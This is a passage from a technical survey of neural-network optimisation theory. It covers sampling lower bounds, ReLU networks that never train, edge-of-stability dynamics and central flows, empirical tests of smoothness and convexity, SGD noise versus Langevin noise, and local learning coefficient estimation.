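In the worst case, any sampler needs at least on the order of κ queries if d is at least of order (log κ)². Known algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, by contrast, a good start reduces the dependence on κ to √κ.

The lower bound holds even if the algorithm is given the location of the only minimum and starts from a distribution close to the target. Zhou and Suzuki hide a constant fraction of the probability in a narrow set of directions, as in Chak's cone, and prove that the log-Sobolev constant of the resulting distribution remains bounded.

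This limits what further work on algorithms can achieve. The number of steps in the theorem of Naldi and colleagues grows like C_LS². With the best possible dependence it would grow like C_LS, which is still exponentially large if C_LS is. A better guarantee requires either proving that C_LS is small for the particular loss or avoiding sampling, as several of the proofs for wide networks do.

### Noise and arbitrary labels

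Tsipory and colleagues avoid the log-Sobolev constant but require β to be at least of order n. They argue that no bound covering arbitrary labels can do much better. If the Langevin diffusion with β much smaller than n reached a low training loss on every dataset, its error on new data would be close to its training error, by the generalisation bound of Harel and colleagues. But no network can predict new coin-flip labels better than chance, so the training error on such labels cannot be low.

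The same argument gives numerical lower bounds on the training error. Take 60,000 examples with random binary labels, so that the error rate on new data is exactly 50%, and a starting loss of 0.69. At β = 245, which is about √n, the generalisation gap is at most 0.04 with 95% probability, so the expected training error is at least 46%. At β = 6,000 it is at least 31%. These lower bounds hold for any network width and training time, because the generalisation bound depends on neither.

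Tsipory and colleagues state their result as a limit, with β = n^0.99 as an example. For 60,000 examples, this choice gives a generalisation bound of 0.56, which is too weak to rule out a perfect fit.

The argument applies to Langevin training whose weight decay matches the starting distribution, and it depends on the labels being arbitrary. When labels follow a pattern, the training loss and the loss on new data can both be low, so a smaller β could suffice. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that a proof could use this by assuming structured labels or by adding a term that measures how hard the labels are to fit.

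### ReLU networks that never start learning

The counterexamples so far use specially built losses or labels, but ordinary ReLU networks can fail in a simpler way. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every input, the gradient with respect to its incoming weights is zero and they never change. If every unit in a hidden layer is like this, the network's output is the same for every input, and training can only adjust that constant.

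*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves a general non-convergence theorem for fully connected networks of any width and depth, with bounded inputs and activation functions that are flat on some interval. The theorem holds for any step sizes and for most popular optimisers, including SGD with momentum and Adam. Unless the best prediction is the same for every input, with positive probability the loss on new data stays at least a fixed amount above its lowest achievable value for the entire run.

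Do and colleagues call this conclusion rather weak because it does not say how large the probability is. For example, with one input between 0 and 1 and standard Gaussian weights and biases, a ReLU unit is inactive on the whole interval with probability 3/8. The probability that a randomly initialized layer is entirely inactive is about 0.7% for 5 units, but below 10⁻⁴² for 100 units.

The failure becomes more likely with depth, and Do and colleagues prove that its probability approaches 1 for sufficiently deep networks. In the second hidden layer and beyond, all incoming signals are non-negative, so a layer is certainly inactive if all its weights and biases are negative. With two units per layer, the chance of this is 1 in 64 per layer, and at least one of 200 such layers is inactive in about 96% of starts. By the same calculation, a network with ten units per layer would need about 10³³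 layers before failure became likely. Practical networks are much wider, and they often have connections that skip layers, which the theorem does not cover.

Training misses the exact global minimum much more often than it fails completely. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) showed that SGD and Adam fail to converge to global minimisers when they train deep ReLU networks. One reason is that a single inactive unit leaves the network with less capacity than its architecture allows. In the one-input example, the chance that all 20 units start active is below 1 in 10,000. But losing a few units out of many may raise the loss only slightly, so a network that misses the global minimum can still perform well.

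Added Gaussian noise moves the weights of an inactive unit even when their gradient is zero, so the unit can become active again. This gives SGLD an advantage over SGD, whose batch noise does not move these weights because every batch gradient for an inactive unit is zero.

### A low loss with a slowly improving classifier

Training can also succeed by one measure and be very slow by another. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, −1 in one class and 1 in the other. The best decision boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both examples, because small changes to the inputs are least likely to change the prediction there.

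Gradient descent with the exponential loss does move the boundary towards 0. After each unit has specialised on one example, the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights and b₁ and b₂ the biases. The numerator converges to a constant c that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps t, because the gradients shrink as the examples become better classified. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the distance from the best boundary falls like 1/log t for almost all starts that already classify both examples correctly.

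Their update rules imply that x* is roughly c/log(ηt) and the training loss is roughly 1/(ηt). With c = 1 and η = 0.01, the boundary takes about 2.2 million steps to come within 0.1 of the best position and about 49 billion to come within 0.05. The training loss is already below 0.0001 after 2.2 million steps. In their experiments with common random starts, the boundary often converged even more slowly than the theorem indicates.

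The slow rate is therefore compatible with fast bounds on the training loss, such as the 1/T rate that Emmanouilidis and colleagues proved for cross-entropy. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove the slow rate only for the small network, but they expect the same dynamics in larger networks, which could contain these two units.

### Computational hardness

Query bounds apply to algorithms that access the loss only as a black box, but a training algorithm also knows the architecture and all the examples. Even with this information, training is hard in the worst case if P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden threshold units and one output unit can classify a given training set correctly. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every other problem in NP.

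Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier showed that the known brute-force methods for training two-layer ReLU networks are essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Lance Fortnow describes the hypothesis's refutation by an OpenAI system in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and the proof is machine-checked. Lower bounds that depend on the hypothesis no longer follow, although the refutation does not by itself provide a faster training algorithm. NP-hardness is unaffected because P versus NP is still open, and so are the query lower bounds, which count evaluations and assume nothing about computational complexity.

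### Worst cases and typical data

NP-hardness concerns the hardest datasets for a fixed architecture. Blum and Rivest's examples encode a combinatorial puzzle, and the network has just enough units to represent a solution if one exists. The theorems for wide networks assume enough units for gradient descent to fit any labels on sufficiently distinct inputs, even when training a tiny network to fit the same data is hard.

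Even a modest increase in width may help. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) bounds how much one extra hidden unit raises the probability that a random start lies within ε of a global minimum. Apart from a constant that depends on the curvature of the loss, the probability increases once

(sum of the sizes of the output weights) × (width + 1)²

is larger than about ε^(−1/4). For ε = 0.0001, ε^(−1/4) is 10, which a network with a few units can exceed. In the paper's experiments, one network learned to reproduce the outputs of another, and wider networks converged in fewer steps with both SGD and Adam.

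The query bounds have a similar limitation. Chak points out that his theorem fixes the algorithm before choosing the loss, and that a particular loss may well allow efficient sampling. The theorem does not apply if accurate prior information about the loss guided the design of the algorithm. Neural networks offer such information because their losses come from a known architecture and from data with regularities. A proof can avoid the lower bounds by using these regularities, but it must state them as assumptions that someone can check on real networks. The width result above is a limited step in this direction. It is derived for networks with one input and one output, and the experiments include targets generated by another network, which a network of the same kind can fit exactly.

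## Measurements of the assumptions during real training

Chak's argument allows for better guarantees that rely on regularities of neural networks, if someone can check those regularities. Smoothness, convexity and dissipativity are hard to check because they apply to every possible weight vector, while a training run visits only those along one path. But at each step of a run, researchers can compute the quantity that a condition limits and see how large it gets.

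### Quantities to track during a run

For smoothness, the quantity is the change in the gradient divided by the distance moved:

‖∇f(w_k) − ∇f(w_{k−1})‖ / ‖w_k − w_{k−1}‖.

Both gradients use the same batch, whose loss is f. If f is smooth with constant M, this ratio never exceeds M.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tracked this ratio together with two tests of convexity. The convexity gap compares the current weights with a reference point v:

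f(w_k) − f(v) − ⟨∇f(w_k), w_k − v⟩.

A convex function lies above its tangents, so its gap is never positive. The convexity ratio covers the whole run:

Σ_k ⟨∇F(w_k), w_k − w*⟩ / Σ_k (F(w_k) − F(w*)),

where w* stands for the final weights of an earlier run. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. Many proofs for SGD bound the numerator and then use convexity to turn this into a bound on the loss. If the ratio is only K, for some K between 0 and 1, the same proofs still work, but the bounds are 1/K times larger.

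The convexity ratio depends on the choice of w*. In the two-weight network, at a point a = b = t with t between 0 and 1, the numerator term divided by the denominator term is 4t/(1 + t) if w* is the minimum (1, 1). This rises from 0.36 at t = 0.1 toward 2 as t approaches 1. If w* is the equally good minimum (−1, −1), the quotient is −4t/(1 − t), which is negative for every such t. A negative convexity ratio can therefore mean that the earlier run ended in a different minimum.

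### Results by task

Tran and colleagues first ran the tests on convex problems, where the gap was never positive, as expected. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. They used both SGD with momentum and AdamW for each task.

| Task | Average gap between successive steps | Convexity ratio |
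|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | negative | above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGD |
| ImageNet | positive | as poor as for GPT-2 |
| BERT | changes sign | between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 | negative | negative |

Convex analysis could thus explain the CIFAR-10 runs and, with bounds ten times larger, the BERT runs. It could not explain the GPT-2 or ImageNet runs, at least with the reference points that Tran and colleagues used.

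The negative gap for GPT-2 compares neighbouring points, so it is not a contradiction. For a quadratic loss, the gap between successive steps equals minus half the curvature along the step times the squared step length. A negative gap therefore shows only that the loss curves upwards along the last step, which is one of at least 124 million directions in GPT-2's parameter space.

The smoothness ratios stayed bounded in every run, but with tuned step-size schedules they often reached values between 1,000 and 1,000,000. With M in that range, the descent argument in the worked example for SGD requires between 800 million and 800 billion steps, compared with 80 million at M = 100. The 2017 theorem of Raginsky and colleagues is even more sensitive to M. With m = 0.1, raising M from 10 to 1,000 lowers its cap on the step size from about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ to about 4 × 10⁻³⁶.

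The ratio also rose whenever the step size fell, including at each staged reduction in the ImageNet schedule. With a constant step size, it usually dropped early in training, then climbed to a plateau. So M is not a fixed property of the loss that one can measure first and then use to choose η.

### Testing the descent argument

The descent argument assumes that steps reduce the loss on average. To test this, Tran and colleagues computed the inner product of each step with the gradient at the new weights. They measured that gradient on a fresh batch because the batch that produced the step would bias the result in the step's favor. A negative value means the loss is still falling in the direction of the step, and a positive value means the step went past the lowest point in that direction.

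The average was positive in almost every neural-network experiment. The exception was GPT-2 on one text collection, but the average became positive there too when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data, and it was also positive when they switched to another collection. They conclude that the descent argument does not describe practical training.

For a quadratic loss, the inner product equals the change in the loss plus half the curvature along the step times the squared step length. The average inner product is positive when curvature and noise together cancel more than half of the decrease predicted from the gradient. The loss can still fall in that case, but more slowly than the descent argument assumes, because in that argument curvature cancels at most half of the predicted decrease and noise is treated separately.

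Tran and colleagues also tested a way to avoid the smoothness assumption. They multiplied each update by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected change in the loss then equals the expected inner product between the original update and the gradient at the new weights, whether or not the loss is smooth, so proofs that use this identity don't need a value of M. In runs with GPT-2, the running totals of the loss changes and the inner products stayed close.

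### The edge of stability

The stability limit of gradient descent explains the plateau in the smoothness ratio. For the quadratic loss ½Sw², each step multiplies w by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step. For a general loss, the sharpness plays the role of S, so gradient descent should become unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

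Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found in 2021 that training can succeed even though the sharpness does not stay below this limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows the usual pattern in a Vision Transformer, an attention-based image network, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with exact gradients and η = 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the bouncing died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability. Researchers have not explained why the sharpness initially rises.

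The two-weight network shows how a large step size rules out some minima. Its minima are the points (a, 1/a), where the sharpness is a² + 1/a². With η = 0.25, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η = 8. From (3, 0), very small steps lead to (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.2. With η = 0.25, the weights overshoot, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.15 in two steps. The oscillation also reduces a, and after ten steps the weights are close to (2.34, 0.43), where the sharpness is 5.7 and the loss is almost zero. The sharpness does not climb back to 8 because training stops once the loss is zero. In larger networks, the loss keeps falling for thousands of steps, and the sharpness keeps returning to 2/η.

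At the edge of stability, the classical proofs' step-size condition η ≤ 1/M fails, because M is at least as large as the sharpness and therefore at least 2/η. Reducing η does not help if the sharpness then rises to the new threshold. The descent bound on the average squared gradient has a floor of Mησ², which is at least σ² at every step size if M is always at least 1/η. The proofs apply again only when η is so small that the sharpness never gets near 2/η.

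### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues describe the smoothed path of the weights instead of the individual steps. Suppose the weights alternate between w̄ + xu and w̄ − xu, where u is the sharpest direction and x is the size of the bounce. Averaging the gradients at these two points cancels the terms proportional to x and leaves

∇F(w̄) + (x²/2)∇S(w̄),

where S is the sharpness. The bouncing therefore pushes the centre w̄ towards lower sharpness, and a larger bounce pushes harder. This is why the weights don't diverge. The central flow follows this average gradient downhill and sets x² to exactly the value that stops the sharpness from rising above 2/η. It amounts to gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The loss along this smooth path falls steadily even when the loss of the actual weights jumps around. Cohen and colleagues derived the flow informally,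 but it accurately predicted long runs of gradient descent on a range of architectures.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, identifies a setting in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The loss is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε along its floor. The weights bounce across the valley at every step, the size of the bounce and the sharpness regulate each other over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The derivation assumes that the limit stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier notes artificial examples where this fails.

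Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, criticises the central flow as hard to simulate, because each step requires the sharpest directions and the solution of a constrained problem. Marion's alternative has one equation each for the centre, the direction and the size of the bounce. The size obeys

dx/dt = (S(w̄) − 2/η)x,

so it grows above the threshold and shrinks below it, and the sharpness settles near 2/η without a constraint. The basic version costs about three times as much as gradient descent. It also reproduces the early swings in sharpness that the central flow averages out.

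A third model, the rod flow, treats two successive weight vectors as the ends of a rod. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both it and the central flow from a single function of two weight vectors,

F(w) + F(v) − ‖w − v‖²/(2η).

Its stationary points are the stationary points of F and the pairs of points between which gradient descent alternates forever. The rod flow averages over single steps, and the central flow also averages over the slower cycles in sharpness. Regis and Chewi correct an error in the original rod flow and extend the central flow to momentum methods and Adam. Both flows tracked real runs well, but their derivations are informal. Berthier says that his method neither proves convergence nor bounds the error, and a finite-time guarantee would need that bound.

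### What is known for noisy training

These models assume exact gradients. Cohen and colleagues point to experiments that found similar dynamics in SGD, but they leave a central flow for SGD as an open problem. They also note that the usual continuous-time models of SGD, such as the one Lugosi and Nualart analyse, lose their noise as the batch grows to the full training set and become gradient flow. Gradient flow describes gradient descent poorly at the edge of stability, so these SGD models can't be accurate for every batch size and step size.

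The theory of Langevin methods has a similar problem. For a quadratic loss with curvature S, the weights under LMC settle to a variance of

1/(βS(1 − ηS/2)),

while the Gibbs distribution has variance 1/(βS). At ηS = 1.9, just below the edge of stability, the variance is 20 times too large, and at ηS = 2 it grows without limit. The convergence proofs avoid this by taking steps far shorter than those that lead to the edge of stability.

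### Whether the gradient becomes small

Training at the edge of stability does not settle at a stationary point. Marion notes that successive gradients in this regime point in nearly opposite directions, a pattern that experiments have found across architectures. Most of the gradient then comes from bouncing between the sides of the loss valley and gives little information about progress along it.

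The gradient can be misleading because it can be large when the loss is nearly as low as it can get. With η = 0.01 and sharpness 200, a bounce of size 0.01 gives a gradient of norm 2 but raises the loss by only 0.01 above the valley floor. Shrinking the bounce to 0.0005 would reduce the gradient norm to 0.1 but lower the loss by less than 0.01. The gradient can also be zero at a saddle where the loss is high.

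In *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun find another sign that the gradient norm is a poor measure of progress. Momentum often speeds up training in practice, but for three methods that use it, they prove lower bounds on the average gradient norm that can exceed the upper bounds for the same methods without momentum. Judging methods by this norm could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

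### Smoothness layer by layer

A weaker assumption may fit real networks better. The generalised smoothness condition, which Liang and Luo also analysed, lets the constant grow with the gradient, as M₀ + M₁‖∇F‖. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, give each layer i its own constants:

‖∇_i F(w) − ∇_i F(v)‖ ≤ (M₀ + M₁‖∇_i F(w)‖) · ‖w_i − v_i‖.

They trained a GPT-2-sized language model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps using Scion, an optimiser that moves each layer a fixed distance at every step. They measured gradients and distances with matrix norms matched to Scion. The fitted formula tracked the measured smoothness ratios closely, with M₀ close to zero in every layer. M₁ was about 70 for the transformer layers and 1.3 for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

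If M₀ is zero, the theorem of Riabinin and colleagues gives a step length of 1/M₁, which is 0.014 for the transformer layers and 0.77 for the embedding. Earlier tuning by hand had produced 0.018 and 1.08. They take the similarity as evidence that theory can replace tuning.

But the way they measured the ratios may have produced much of this agreement. In this experiment they divided the difference between gradients from two different batches by the distance moved, which the optimiser had fixed at 0.018 for the transformer layers and 1.08 for the embedding. If batch noise dominated both gradients, their difference would be about √2 times as long as either one. The fit would then give M₀ = 0 and M₁ = √2/distance, which is 79 for the transformer layers and 1.3 for the embedding, close to the measured values of 70 and 1.3. Repeating the measurement with other step lengths would show whether the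 recommended length depends on the length used.

Two other experiments partly address this objection. Riabinin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients, which removes the batch noise, and the condition again held approximately, with M₁ about 3 for most layers and 0.03 for the final one. But even without noise, two gradients of equal length can differ by at most twice that length, so a fixed step distance still limits the ratio. In runs with AdamW, which does not fix the distance, they also found a good fit and a similar gap between the transformer layers and the embedding. Shulgin (2026), whose thesis *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* includes this work, stresses that smoothness varies greatly between layers, which is a problem for any theorem with a single M.

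The condition would make the bounds much more realistic. With exact gradients, and with M₀ = 0 and M₁ = 70 in every layer, the theorem guarantees that the sum of the layers' gradient norms falls to ε or below within 2ΔM₁/ε steps. For Δ = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 14,000 steps. But with batch noise, the bound again decreases only as the number of steps to the power −1/4.

### Gradients that point towards the final weights

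Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, measured something close to dissipativity. They trained a network, saved its final weights w*, and repeated the identical run while computing

⟨g_k, w_k − w*⟩ / ‖w_k − w*‖² and ‖g_k‖ / ‖w_k − w*‖.

The first quantity is positive when a gradient step heads towards w*. A positive lower bound on it would be a form of dissipativity with b = 0, measured from w* instead of the origin. The first quantity divided by the second is the cosine of the angle between the batch gradient g_k and w_k − w*.

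The cosines were small but almost always positive. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, none was negative, and most lay between 0.0075 and 0.02. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a few were negative, but the cosine was above 0.0018 for most of training. For a transformer on WikiText-2, the cosine stayed above 0.05 after the second epoch (pass through the data).

Such values could support a finite-time bound. If the first quantity never fell below μ and the second never exceeded L, each step of SGD with step size μ/L² would multiply the squared distance to w* by at most 1 − μ²/L². With μ/L = 0.01, reducing the squared distance tenfold would take at most about 23,000 steps. But w* is known only after the run ends, so the bound can't predict where a new run will go.

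The choice of w* also creates a bias. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that even a random walk in high dimensions appears to head for its own endpoint, with a cosine of about 1 over the square root of the number of steps left. A cosine of 0.0075 matches a random walk with about 18,000 steps to go, and 0.0018 matches one with about 309,000. Better evidence that the measured cosines do not come from this bias alone is that they stayed roughly flat for most of training, while those of a random walk rise steadily. The same measurements on two artificial losses, one convex but very noisy and one strongly non-convex, gave erratic and sometimes negative values, so the method does not guarantee a positive result.

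### Conditions that a path cannot settle

A single positive convexity gap refutes convexity, and a single smoothness ratio above M refutes smoothness with that M, but no run can confirm either condition. For example, when the two-weight network trains from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the sharpness along the path never exceeds 2, so every measurement is consistent with M = 2, even though no M holds for the whole plane. The lack of a global M matters less for the descent argument, which needs smoothness only near the path.

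Dissipativity is even harder to test, because a finite run cannot show that it fails unless someone fixes the constants m and b in advance. The weights and gradients on a finite path are bounded, so a large enough b always satisfies the condition there. For example, the condition holds with m = 1 and b = 2.5 on the path from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), even though the loss is not dissipative without weight decay.

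For some layers, algebra can show whether the assumptions hold. Batch normalisation rescales the output of a ResNet's convolutional layers, so multiplying such a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. The gradient is therefore orthogonal to these weights and they contribute zero to ⟨w, ∇F(w)⟩, so dissipativity fails without weight decay. Weight decay adds the pull toward zero that dissipativity needs, but smoothness fails near zero because halving these weights doubles the gradient of the original loss and quadruples its curvature.

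The Poincaré and log-Sobolev constants depend on ridges in the loss that a training run may never cross. In the two-weight network with λ = 0.1 and β = 50, a run of a million LMC steps with η = 0.01 would almost certainly stay near one of the two minima, so measurements from the run would not show that the other minimum exists or how large C_P is.

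## Experiments with noisy training of neural networks

Most practitioners add no Gaussian noise to their gradients, so the Langevin theory can describe ordinary training only if batch noise acts like Gaussian noise.

### The temperature of SGD

Suppose first that it does, so that each weight's gradient contains an independent error with variance σ². (In this section σ² refers to a single weight, and the total over all weights is dσ².) A step of SGD then adds noise of variance η²σ² to each weight, and a step of LMC adds noise of variance 2η/β. The two are equal when

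β = 2/(ησ²).

Averaging over a batch of B examples divides σ² by B. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that when the noise is roughly equal in all directions, the temperature 1/β is therefore proportional to η/B. Doubling both the step size η and the batch size B leaves the temperature unchanged.

For example, if a total noise variance of 1 is spread over a million weights and η = 0.1, then σ² is 10⁻⁶ and β is 20 million. In a quadratic bowl, the average excess loss d/(2β) is 0.025. But the time to cross a ridge of height 0.1 is on the order of e^2,000,000, so on this description SGD would effectively never leave a basin of that depth.

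### How batch noise differs

The Langevin description does not hold for the two-weight network. Let the target at each step be 1 plus a fresh random error ζ with variance 1. The gradient is then (b, a) multiplied by r = ab − 1 − ζ. On the valley floor, where ab = 1, the noise points straight across the valley, and its variance is a² + b², which is also the sharpness. Langevin noise has the same strength in both directions and at all points.

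Batch noise and Langevin noise move the weights differently along the valley of minima. Each SGD step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so the weights drift slowly along the valley towards a = b, the flattest minimum. With η = 0.01, a² − b² shrinks tenfold in about 22,000 steps. Langevin noise adds the same amount to a² and b² on average, so it barely pushes the weights towards a = b, and they wander along the valley. If the targets contain no random error, batch noise vanishes on the valley floor and the weights stop moving under SGD.

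Larger networks show similar behaviour. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes batch noise as extremely uneven across directions, with the weights fluctuating quickly across the set of zero-error solutions and drifting slowly along it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the noise in each component of the target fades once the network has learned that component. In its experiments, the noise changed only the speed of learning.

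Batch noise may also have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian. According to the review, the weights could then jump out of a basin, and their escape time would depend mainly on the basin's width instead of its depth, so the formula exp(β × height) would no longer apply. But Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, found no sign of heavy tails in a network with 11,160 weights. In 94.6% of their tests, the noise was statistically indistinguishable from a Gaussian, about the share expected from true Gaussian noise. Their batches contained about 560 examples, and averaging over that many makes noise more Gaussian, so noise from smaller batches could still have heavy tails.

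Even Gaussian batch noise need not give Langevin behaviour at real step sizes. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, work out the case of a single weight whose curvature varies between batches, with mean S and variance Γ. Under SGD, the variance of the weight settles at

ησ²/(S(2 − ηS) − ηΓ),

while the usual Langevin approximation gives ησ²/(2S − ηΓ). With η = 0.1, S = 10 and Γ = 50, the true variance is three times the approximate one. With Γ = 150, the approximation predicts a finite variance, but under SGD the variance grows exponentially.

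They also find that in nearly flat directions the variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, so SGD has no stationary distribution to approach. In their measurements on vision and language models, the variance stayed bounded in some directions and kept growing in others. Weight decay would eventually bound the variance in the latter, but with λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1 this takes on the order of 100,000 steps.

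### Swapping the noise and removing it

Several experiments replaced batch noise to find out which of its properties matter. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) computed the gradient over the whole training set, added noise of equal strength in every direction, and concluded that the structure of batch noise is important. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) kept the size and covariance of batch noise but changed its distribution. Every distribution it tried helped performance on new data as much as real batch noise did. It also closed the gap between large and small batches by adding suitable noise to the large ones. These results suggest that the Gaussian shape of Langevin noise does little harm, and that its equal strength in all directions is the larger departure from SGD.

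Other experiments cast doubt on whether training needs noise. Small batches often give better results than large ones after the same number of epochs, but they also take more steps per epoch. With 50,000 examples, one epoch is 500 steps with batches of 100 and a single step with the full training set. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023) cites work in which the gap closes when small and large batches take the same number of steps, though it also cites evidence that SGD noise favours sparse solutions.

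*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) removed batch noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients. The network reached 95.67% accuracy, matching a highly tuned SGD run, but the images were still randomly altered at each step. With a fixed set of altered images, ten times the size of the original dataset, training had no randomness and accuracy still exceeded 95%, matching SGD on the same images. This is one benchmark, and full-batch steps take a lot of computation, but it shows that a network can train well without the noise that the Langevin theorems rely on.

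### Testing the second-law bound on ten images

The theorem of Tsipory and colleagues requires a width of order n² or more, so they tested it on only n = 10 images of digits, with 64 pixels each. Their network had one hidden layer of 160,000 tanh units and about 12 million weights. They ran LMC five times per setting with η = 0.00001, at β = 10n, 50n and 100n and also without noise.

The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theorem predicts. A rough calculation shows why such a small β can work. The network fits 10 outputs for each of 10 images, so the data make the loss curve upwards in only about 100 directions. Each direction adds about 1/(2β) to the average loss, for a total of 0.1 at β = 500. If each of the 12 million weights added this much, the total would be about 12,000.

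In the noisy runs, the output gradients turned substantially from their initial directions. Tsipory and colleagues take this as evidence against lazy training, but the noise alone would turn the gradients even if the units learned nothing about the images.

A second test used identical noise to train the network and its linear approximation at initialization. The two weight vectors stayed almost parallel, with a cosine distance of about 10⁻⁶. This is weak evidence for laziness, since the shared noise accounts for much of the movement in both. At high enough noise, the network reached a lower loss than its linear approximation, so the two did not compute the same function. A network with three hidden layers of 10,000 units gave similar results, and its output gradients changed direction faster.

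### Checking the loss of the regularised two-layer network

Kumar and colleagues trained two-layer tanh networks with 16 to 1,024 hidden units, with weight decay just above the threshold that their theorem requires, λ = 2. The target function was 2 sin(πx) for x between −½ and ½, and β was 10,000. The training loss, including the penalty, was between 1.50 and 1.56.

The average of (2 sin(πx))² is 2, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 2, or 1 if the squared error includes the usual factor ½. With that factor, the trained networks would do worse than the zero network. Their losses are consistent with the definition that omits it.

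At λ = 2 the penalty keeps the weights so small that tanh is nearly linear, and the network can produce little more than a straight line cx. The smallest penalty for a line of slope c is c²/4. Minimising the squared error plus this penalty gives c ≈ 1.22 and a loss of 1.507. At x = ½ the line equals 0.61, while the target is 2. The squared error alone is about 1.14, or 57% of the original error.

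The noise should then add d/(2β). The input is a single number, so d equals the width, and the prediction is 1.507 + width/20,000.

| Width | Predicted loss | Measured training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.508 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 1.510 | 1.51 |
| 256 | 1.520 | 1.52 |
| 512 | 1.533 | 1.53 |
| 1,024 | 1.558 | 1.56 |

The close agreement at every width confirms the formula for the Gibbs bias, but it also means that the experiment amounts to noisy fitting of a straight line. Kumar and colleagues report that AdamW performs comparably at the same λ and take this as a sign that LMC is a good model of practical training, but any reasonable optimiser would reach the same solution on a problem this close to a convex quadratic.

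### Counting the directions that matter

The two experiments differed in how many directions in weight space contributed to the excess loss. Strong weight decay makes the loss curve in every direction, so every weight contributes. In the wide network fitted to ten images, about 100 of the 12 million directions contributed. The local learning coefficient (LLC) makes this count precise.

Around a minimum, the volume of the region where the loss is at most ε above its lowest value shrinks like a power of ε as ε shrinks, up to logarithms, and the LLC is that power. For a quadratic bowl, it is d/2. For the two-weight network, the region is a strip along the curve ab = 1 with a width proportional to √ε, so the LLC is ½ instead of 1. Near the minimum, the average excess loss under the Gibbs distribution is about LLC/β, which generalises d/(2β).

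One can therefore estimate the LLC by sampling. A Langevin method starts at the minimum, a quadratic penalty keeps it nearby, and the estimate is β times the average rise in the loss. Testing samplers this way requires a network whose true LLC is known, and for most networks computing it exactly is intractable. Hitchcock and Hoogland use deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024. The formula covers the most degenerate minima, where several families of solutions meet. For ten layers of width 1,000 and a target matrix of rank 250, it gives an LLC of about 373,000. Half the number of weights is 5 million, so the Gibbs bias is about 13 times smaller than one would estimate from the number of weights.

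Their benchmark compares five samplers:

- SGLD
- RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which rescale steps much as Adam does
- SGHMC, which adds momentum
- SGNHT, which adds momentum and adjusts the friction as it runs.

Each run took 50,000 steps with batches of 500 from a million examples, and the estimate used the last 5,000 steps. The experiments covered 100 networks per setting, in size classes from about 100,000 to 100 million weights.

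Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was near zero. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs, though their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million. At less degenerate minima, however, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD consistently overestimated the LLC, and the momentum methods did best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test such minima only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

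These results matter for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers track the LLC during training, in language models with up to 100 million weights, because changes in it correspond to qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer. The true values there are unknown, but RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent estimates and failed visibly when the step size was too large, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

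### Sampling a whole network with batch gradients

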